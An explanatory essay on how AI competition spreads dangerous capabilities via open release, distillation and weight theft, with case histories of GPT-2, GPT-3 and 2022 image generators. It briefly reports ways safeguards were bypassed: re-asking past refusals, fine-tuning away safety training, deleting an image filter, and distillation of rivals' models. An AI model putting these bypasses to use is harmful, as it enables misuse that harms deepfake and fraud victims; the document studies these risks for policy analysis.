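# How AI races spread dangerous capabilities through release, imitation and theft

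## How competition spreads dangerous AI capabilities and shortens defenders' time

An AI race is a competition among companies, and among the governments that back them, to build the most capable AI models and win users for them. A capability that only one developer has tends to spread to others, because a rival releases a similar model, a rival trains its own model on the leading model's answers, or someone steals the leading model. Much of this spread is useful, but some capabilities help attackers as well as defenders. Defenders can prepare for these only between when they first use the capability and when people who mean harm can use it too.

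### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable of their time. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Anyone who has the weights therefore has most of what the training money bought. To use them, they need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights.

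With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models put the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but most come without the data and code that produced them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

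The difference affects how well developers can prevent misuse. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. On their own servers, they also use filters to block dangerous answers, and their staff watch for abuse and ban the users responsible. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the server-side protection, and people who have the weights can often undo the refusal training too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met little resistance when it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

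A more thorough method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that only one competent team has to do this, because it can then upload the altered model for people with no skill to use.

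A developer also cannot take a release back. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and anyone who has one can post it again. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, helped write their framework, so it is unlikely to be meant as a case against openness.

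Three AI capabilities cause the most concern. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps attackers or defenders depending on who finds the flaw first. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for such flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one. Models may also help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. Image and voice generators can produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, or convincing fakes for fraud and blackmail. These harms are already well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are.

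### Release, imitation and theft

Release is the most visible of the three routes. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model, or opens a service with weak controls. Competition pushes developers to release sooner, since a company that holds a model back for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some of the people who test frontier models say they now get far less time with them before release. This is evidence that developers are hurrying, but it does not establish that any particular dangerous model was released as a result.

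Waiting also puts a developer at a disadvantage because a lead does not last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that capabilities become cheap so quickly that a company can hardly keep a market advantage by standing still. A developer behind the leader can compete by giving its weights away and winning users on price and freedom of use. In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per solved task, against $15.17 for a closed model of similar skill. Developers can also have motives other than rivalry, since open weights let researchers study a model from the inside, let hospitals or banks keep their data at home, and let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. The release date alone is therefore not enough to tell why a developer published a model's weights.

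Imitation works mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a developer that distills a competitor's model can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. This appeals to a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, partly by using what the leader has shown or sold. The leader cannot easily withhold the answers that a follower learns from, because it earns its money by selling them. Anthropic adds that the copy is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and that if the follower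 then publishes the copy's weights, the capability spreads beyond any government's control. Anthropic was accusing three competitors and had an interest in this conclusion, but distillation can spread capabilities this way whether or not the accusation is true.

Theft does not require the leader's cooperation. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees, and defined five security levels. These range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The higher levels make it harder for staff to work with the model. At SL3, staff can access the weights only through software that hinders copying. At SL4, the company isolates the storage, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it, and bans personal devices from the area.

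For a company in a race, that burden means lost time. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls it "simply untenable" for a firm to adopt a measure that halves its research speed or drives its researchers to a competitor, so firms tighten security gradually. The forum post *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else. Both sources argue from incentives, and neither measures how much security companies have given up for speed. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weight theft, though weights had leaked.

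### The head start

A little notation shows how the routes combine. It is an expository device, not an established model, and nobody can read its quantities off real data with much precision. Let A be the date on which defenders gain access to a capability. Let R, I and T be the dates on which release, imitation and theft would each put it, without safeguards, in the hands of others. The defenders' head start is

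W = min(R, I, T) − A

If defenders need a time D to prepare, by repairing software for instance, the period in which they are exposed is

max(0, D − W)

Suppose defenders get access to a model at month 0 and need eight months to prepare. An imitator will release an equivalent model at month 5, a thief will steal the original at month 9, and a rival will publish its own equivalent at month 12.

| Case | Release | Imitation | Theft | Head start W | Exposed months (D = 8) |
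|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Theft prevented | 12 | 5 | never | 5 | 3 |
| Imitation delayed | 12 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Even perfect security against theft would give the defenders no extra time here, because the imitator gets the capability before the thief does. Delaying the imitator by three months would close the gap entirely. Delaying the imitator past month 9 would not help more unless someone also stopped or delayed the thief, who gets the capability that month.

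In practice the dates depend on one another. An imitator cannot start distilling a model until it can query the model, so a developer lengthens W by giving defenders access before it opens the API to everyone. This is one reason for staged release, in which a few users get access before the rest. In 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

AISI calls the lag between closed models and equivalent open-weight ones "preparation time" for defenders, and estimated it at four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026. This lag only approximates W, because the true head start is shorter if most defenders could not use the closed model on the day it was released, or if attackers had already found a way around its safeguards.

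The notation also doesn't specify who the "others" are. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who change nothing in a model to actors with the money and computers of a major developer. Publication reaches all four tiers at once, while theft by a state may reach only the top one. That state can run the model at scale, and if the model can automate research, the damage goes far beyond a company's lost advantage, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns in the case of China. But a state has little reason to share the model with criminals and good reason to keep the theft quiet, so defenders may not learn that their head start is over. Publication gives the model to criminals and lone attackers, but everyone can see it happen and defenders get the same tool. Strictly speaking, W needs a separate calculation for each kind of attacker.

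### Spread without a race

Some of this would happen if no developer had a rival. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. An investment of i dollars buys a number of arithmetic operations, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance p, so that

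p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which is called the performance effect.

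Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads in three steps. At first only the largest investor can train a model that has it, then a company with a moderate budget can, and finally an individual can. By then the performance effect has given the largest investor models well beyond X, which it may be able to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues see two limits to this advantage. In some tasks performance reaches a ceiling and the laggards catch up. In others attack is easier than defence. For example, even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

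The basic model assumes that everyone shares equally in the efficiency gains and uses only models they have trained themselves. Publishing weights and espionage both break the second assumption, and Pilz and colleagues treat them as separate channels. Distillation is also a shortcut. The follower still trains a model, but gets much of the training material from someone who has already paid to produce it.

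That suggests a way to estimate the race's share. If a newcomer could first afford to train the capability from scratch in month 24, the imitator in the example, which released its model in month 5, brought the date forward by 19 months. This estimate is rough because some people publish weights out of conviction, and rivalry probably also speeds up the algorithmic gains behind the trend. Real figures also combine the effects of cheaper computing and developers' decisions to publish their models. For example, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that small models often do better on tests than in real use.

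### Adaptation buffers

If dangerous capabilities get cheaper regardless, they may not stay contained for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues against the view that society must keep misusable AI away from bad actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking up weights and building in safeguards. She distinguishes policies that target the most advanced systems at any moment from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced systems need enormous, visible computing clusters, while a fixed capability becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to check anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls would grow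 more invasive and less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to strengthen defences. Operators of power and water systems could rework their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive tools. Against biological attack, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. The buffer can begin before W does, because it starts when people can clearly forecast the capability. Better forecasts would therefore lengthen it, as would limited measures to delay wide availability. Toner favours both, and considers the existing lag between closed and open models valuable.

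The disagreement is therefore narrower than the piece's title suggests. Containment is meant to increase W, the time within which adaptation has to be finished, and Toner objects to containment mainly as a permanent plan. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* raises the related objection that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. The earlier *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presented adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities.

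Toner concedes that time is the strategy's weak point. Several threats might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Critical infrastructure may prove very hard to overhaul. Toner also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, where there is less experience to adapt from. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far on how well most resilience measures work against harm from AI, so estimates of D are uncertain even where the head start is fairly well known.

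## 2019 to 2021: language models held back, then replicated

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several realistic paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including fake news, impersonation of people online, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore released the model in stages, publishing a small version first and larger ones as it learned more about the risks.

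OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, or individual weights, in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

In the meantime, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research organisations. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the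 full model's text, but it thought a detector would need 99.9 per cent accuracy in real use.

### Replicating GPT-2

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models followed OpenAI in limiting what they released. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of their model, Grover, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a full-size replication in June and then decided not to publish it. Leahy admitted in his *Addendum* that he had lacked some details of OpenAI's method and had let his training and test data mix, so he could not use his figures to show that his model matched GPT-2.

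Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published OpenGPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI was still withholding its GPT-2 model of the same size. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google donated. OpenGPT-2 predicted the next words about as well as GPT-2 on most test texts.

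The students argued that delaying release protects people only if a model is hard to replicate, and that this one was not. They added that similar models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publication would help defenders. OpenAI gave the same reason when it released its own weights in November.

Holding back the full model thus delayed the spread of its capabilities by six to nine months. Grover's developers unintentionally shortened the delay. They kept their largest model private, but their code gave the students most of what they needed to train a different one.

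### GPT-3 and the slower race to match it

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and took roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-2. This time OpenAI published no weights, not even for a small version, and sold access through an API.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that Leahy had co-founded, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models were useful but far smaller. Larger companies built models of GPT-3's size and mostly kept them closed.

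| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Open |
| HyperClova | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | Closed |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Open |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Closed, sold through an API |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Closed |
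| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Open |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Closed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Open |

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's project at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed account of this period. Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, surveyed others that had appeared by September 2022, and interviewed people who had trained them. Where developers had not published costs or dates, he estimated them with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

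DeepMind finished Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3, in December 2020. It did not announce Gopher for another year, during which outsiders would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. The first open model that Cottier counted as a match for GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months. He counted it because it scored only about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on 14 shared tests, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. He later accepted that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much weaker than GPT-3 overall. If so, the true lag was longer, and in November 2022 he still knew of no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download.

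### What set the pace

Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle. It made up 87 per cent of a typical project's combined spending on computing and salaries. EleutherAI never got enough computing power, and its GPT-NeoX-20B used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier ranked engineering skill second, because splitting one training run across hundreds of chips is difficult and few people had done it.

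Some groups got the computing power they needed from sponsors. The cloud company CoreWeave lent EleutherAI its chips for free, partly to have customers test new hardware. French state agencies gave computing worth over $3 million to BigScience, an open collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face, to train the language model BLOOM.

Published technical details helped replicators modestly, and publicity mattered more. Almost every developer disclosed its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. Cottier estimated that this saved a replicator about 8 per cent of its computing costs. He thought that if OpenAI had also published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta, which had more experienced engineers, about two weeks sooner. His best guess was that the publicity from GPT-3's release sped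 up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, though his uncertainty interval ran from one to 18 months.

Meanwhile, the cost of training these models was falling. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million, a difference due mainly to Meta's use of newer Nvidia chips. In March 2022 DeepMind published a more efficient way to balance model size and training data, which by Cottier's calculation cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by another two-thirds. Costs kept falling for years. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a programmer retraining the smallest GPT-2.

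GPT-3 stayed out of public hands much longer than GPT-2, mainly because it cost much more to train. OpenAI's stricter secrecy also contributed, though it had publicly described the methods behind both models. Cottier found no case of anyone stealing or leaking a GPT-3-like model, although a successful theft might have gone unnoticed. The developers who followed OpenAI mostly read the papers and trained their own models from scratch, and they did not rely on distillation.

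### The theory of racing

Theorists had been working on AI races well before GPT-2. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

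A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how far skill decides the race, and when it is low, a team can win by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, since the gain e arises only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

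s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

Now let each team know its own capability x, but not its rivals'. Safety becomes x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. If every capability is public, the leader looks only at its margin Δ over the second team and chooses Δ/e. A leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

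| What teams know | High enmity, skill matters (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, risk-taking matters (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when the teams are ignorant. If the teams are bitter rivals, learning about each other raises the risk further, but it can lower the risk when there is less enmity and μ is low. With five teams instead of two, the 0 per cent in the first column would become 60 per cent.

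The result about public information depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead always wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is usually larger, so public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive.

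Neither theoretical model closely fits the language models of 2019 to 2022. Both concern accidents by the developers, while OpenAI feared misuse by other people, and nobody won an outright prize. The closest equivalent to s is how long a developer holds a model back, and here the leaders were more patient than the theory suggests. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 after learning of the replications, and even after others had released larger models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly out of concern about harm.

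News of a rival's progress sped up model development. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This effect is simpler than the one in *Racing to the Precipice* because it didn't depend on what developers learned about their place in the race. GPT-3 showed them that spending far more on training was worthwhile.

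### Openness and the size of the lead

When a developer publishes its methods, rivals can use them. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate the leader from the rest. More developers then work near the frontier, and the leader loses the option of pausing. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work or makes the system slower, a team that does it may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

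Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, and thought it would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. He did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, but he worried about the final stage of a race to superintelligence. GPT-3 can therefore test only the first step of his argument. It supports that step, because OpenAI's published methods helped others to follow, although its greater computing power preserved much of its lead over smaller groups for two years.

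He also explained why companies share work that helps their rivals. Good researchers want to publish, so an employer that forbids it has trouble hiring them. A company may also profit by giving away something that makes people want its other products. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software for training very large models, and sells the chips it runs on. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used Megatron-LM.

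### Motives and misuse

Commercial rivalry explains most of the closed equivalents of GPT-3. Naver, AI21 Labs and Google had products or research positions to defend, and no reason to give the models away. The open replications came largely from people who objected to models being withheld. Meta's researchers wrote that restricted access was holding back work on bias and toxicity, and BigScience said it wanted to change the fact that a few companies controlled the technology. EleutherAI also wanted large models for safety research. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that replication was easy. Curiosity surely played a part, but nobody in these projects gave it as the main reason.

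The distinction is imperfect, since Meta competed with Google, and CoreWeave and Nvidia had hardware to promote. Still, rivalry in these years did more to increase the number of powerful closed models than to make such models publicly available.

By November 2019, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence" that GPT-2 was being misused. Its monitoring turned up some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. This is weak reassurance about later models, because OpenAI could search only where it had access and said it could not know of every threat. It also thought misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more coherent. By 2022, money was not a major barrier. Cottier roughly estimated that someone running BLOOM could produce text equal to 1 per cent of all tweets for a year with about $160,000 of computing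 and $250,000 of labour.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but doubted that GPT-2 deserved "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In April 2026, developers returned to limited release for models that could hack.

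## 2022: image generators go from waiting lists to open release

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called it an important step towards software with human-level abilities. Twenty-three outside researchers had examined the model for flaws and advised OpenAI to start with trusted users only. OpenAI agreed and at first gave access to only about 400 people, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

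As with GPT-3, OpenAI published no weights for DALL-E 2. It also filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked prompts that named famous people, and suspended users who kept trying. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed violations in about 30 per cent of the flagged ones. The safeguards seem to have worked, as Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that they knew of no clear case in which anyone had got particularly offensive pictures out of DALL-E 2.

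Rivalry played some part in the April preview. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to release the model "because they were seeing that others were catching up". OpenAI warned in its document on the model's risks that the preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Brundage was describing how some staff felt, so his remark does not establish that competition changed the date.

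### From a waiting list to a free download

Google described a similar model, Imagen, in May 2022 but released neither the weights nor a public demonstration. It trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and acknowledged that the collection contained pornography and racist slurs. Meta also described a model and withheld it. The Washington Post (2022) noted how soon after DALL-E 2 both companies revealed their work. The timing suggests OpenAI's announcement prompted theirs, though both must have started building their models well before April.

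Smaller developers were less cautious. Boris Dayma led the development of DALL-E mini, a free imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021. According to Popular Science's *The Dall-E Mini image generator’s ridiculousness might be its main appeal*, Dayma's team trained a model roughly 27 times smaller than the original on about 15 million images. Its pictures were often comically bad, but by June anyone could make them, while Google's much better model stayed private. The startup Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July, though the timing is the only evidence that it was responding to DALL-E 2. In August, a Midjourney picture won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair.

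On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list to use DALL·E and charging heavy users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The Next Web had reported in April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to launch the product that summer, so the launch may not have been a response to Midjourney, though it looks like one.

The London startup Stability AI went furthest toward open release. According to ActuIA, it announced on 10 August that about 1,000 researchers would get the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model similar in quality to DALL-E 2. Within days someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI published the weights for everyone on 22 August, so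 the leak brought public access forward by only about five days.

Stability AI's founder, the former hedge fund analyst Emad Mostaque, gave a political reason for openness. In an interview with Mercury, he asked whether people really wanted such a powerful technology to belong to "the big tech guys". His company also sold image generation through its website, DreamStudio, which offered about 1,000 prompts for just under $12, while OpenAI charged $15 for 115 prompts, each of which returned four pictures. Releasing the weights for free advertised the paid service, so openness served both his convictions and his business. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited DALL-E 2 and Imagen among its influences and called image generation "a cooperative field".

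OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. By then DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the decision to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and does not mention rivals. One onlooker quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought DALL-E had already "missed the boat". Competition is a plausible motive, but again only the timing supports it.

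### Why the followers caught up so quickly

All the leading image generators of 2022 used or were moving towards diffusion, a method that teaches a model to remove noise from pictures. During training, software mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a runs from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The model takes the noisy picture and its caption as input and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of dozens of steps, all guided by the user's description.

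Running a diffusion model on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In December 2021, researchers at Heidelberg, Munich and the video-software company Runway had published a version that needs less, called latent diffusion. A separate network compresses the picture, the diffusion model works on the compressed version, and the network then expands the result. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which Stable Diffusion compresses to 16,384, so the diffusion model handles 48 times fewer.

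The training data were public too. LAION, a German non-profit that Stability AI supported, had published LAION-5B, a list of over 5 billion web links to images with their captions. The developers trained Stable Diffusion on the more attractive images, which they selected with a model built on early testers' ratings.

OpenAI had unintentionally helped by publishing CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, in early 2021. LAION used CLIP to discard badly matched captions, and Stable Diffusion uses part of it to interpret the user's prompt. Stability AI could imitate DALL-E 2 with published research and a tool OpenAI had given away, without having to query DALL-E 2 or train on its pictures.

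Training was also cheap by the standards of language models. Mostaque said the model had used 256 of the 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips in Stability AI's cluster, for 150,000 chip-hours in total, which would cost about $600,000 at market prices. That was a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, running the model took 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. BLOOM, the open language model released a month earlier, needed a rack of specialised chips.

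### What users could now do

DreamStudio blocked sexual and violent prompts much as OpenAI did. The downloadable version came with a filter that checked finished pictures, but users could adjust it or switch it off. Stability AI's licence prohibited various harmful uses, but the company could not see what people made at home, so it could not enforce the licence there or ban anyone. Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums for AI-made pornography.

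Mostaque knew that some people would misuse the model. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) quotes him calling many AI enthusiasts "paternalistic" for not trusting society. He expected that hundreds of thousands of developers would build countermeasures and that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

The weights also let people teach the model a particular face. In August, Taipei Times (2022) gave the example of someone retraining it on a large collection of photographs of Donald Trump. Google researchers soon described DreamBooth, a method that needed only three to five pictures to adapt an image generator to one person or object. They had developed it on Imagen, and Google withheld both the model and the DreamBooth code, but programmers rebuilt the method for Stable Diffusion within weeks.

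Casper and colleagues considered this the most serious change. Older methods of making sexual fakes required many pictures of the victim, or time and skill. Now a person with no programming knowledge could make them through a graphical interface. Companies, including NovelAI, also adapted the model. Thieves stole NovelAI's version in October.

### The dispute over version 1.5 and the filtering of version 2.0

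Stability AI soon became more cautious and held back the next version, 1.5. Runway, which had helped create the model, published it on 20 October anyway. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, then withdrew the request. Daniel Jeffries, an executive at Stability AI, said that regulators and the public had raised concerns and that the company wanted to do more to prevent illegal uses before releasing new versions. Runway replied that it had the right to share its own work, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power.

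Runway sold editing tools, so it had commercial reasons to be known as the model's creator, but it did not say it was trying to beat Stability AI to the release. The episode resembles the situation Bostrom worried about, in which many developers are at the frontier. Either company could publish the model, so the more cautious one could delay its release only as long as the other agreed to wait.

For version 2.0, released in November, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported Mostaque's argument that an open model could not safely include both children and pornography, because users would combine them, so the company had to choose. Filtering the training data is a stronger protection than filtering finished pictures, because a user can remove a filter on finished pictures by deleting a line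 of code.

Many users complained of censorship. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it in version 2.1 two weeks later. OpenAI had had a related problem with DALL-E 2, which produced fewer pictures of women after the company removed sexual content from its training data.

Anyone who disliked the new versions could keep using version 1.5 or add the missing material through fine-tuning. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* makes the same point about further protections Stability AI introduced in July 2023. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had already reposted it.

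### Abuse imagery

The most consistent counts of AI-made images of child sexual abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down. Its analysts first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023. That autumn, for *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*, they studied one month of posts on one dark web forum and found that users had shared 20,254 AI-generated images. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. They judged 2,978 to be illegal under UK law, and 2,562 of these realistic enough to count as "pseudo-photographs".

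The forum existed to share abuse material, so these proportions do not apply to AI images in general. The IWF's annual figures cover a wider range of sites. The table combines IWF data for 2023 with later figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). A single report may concern one picture or thousands.

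| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | AI images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | no comparable figure | 6,310 | no comparable figure |

The figure for images in 2024 is calculated from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which reports a total of 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. Within that total, the number of images apparently fell by more than a third, while videos went from almost none to over 3,000. The IWF put 65 per cent of the videos in the most severe legal category. Images then rose again, with more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

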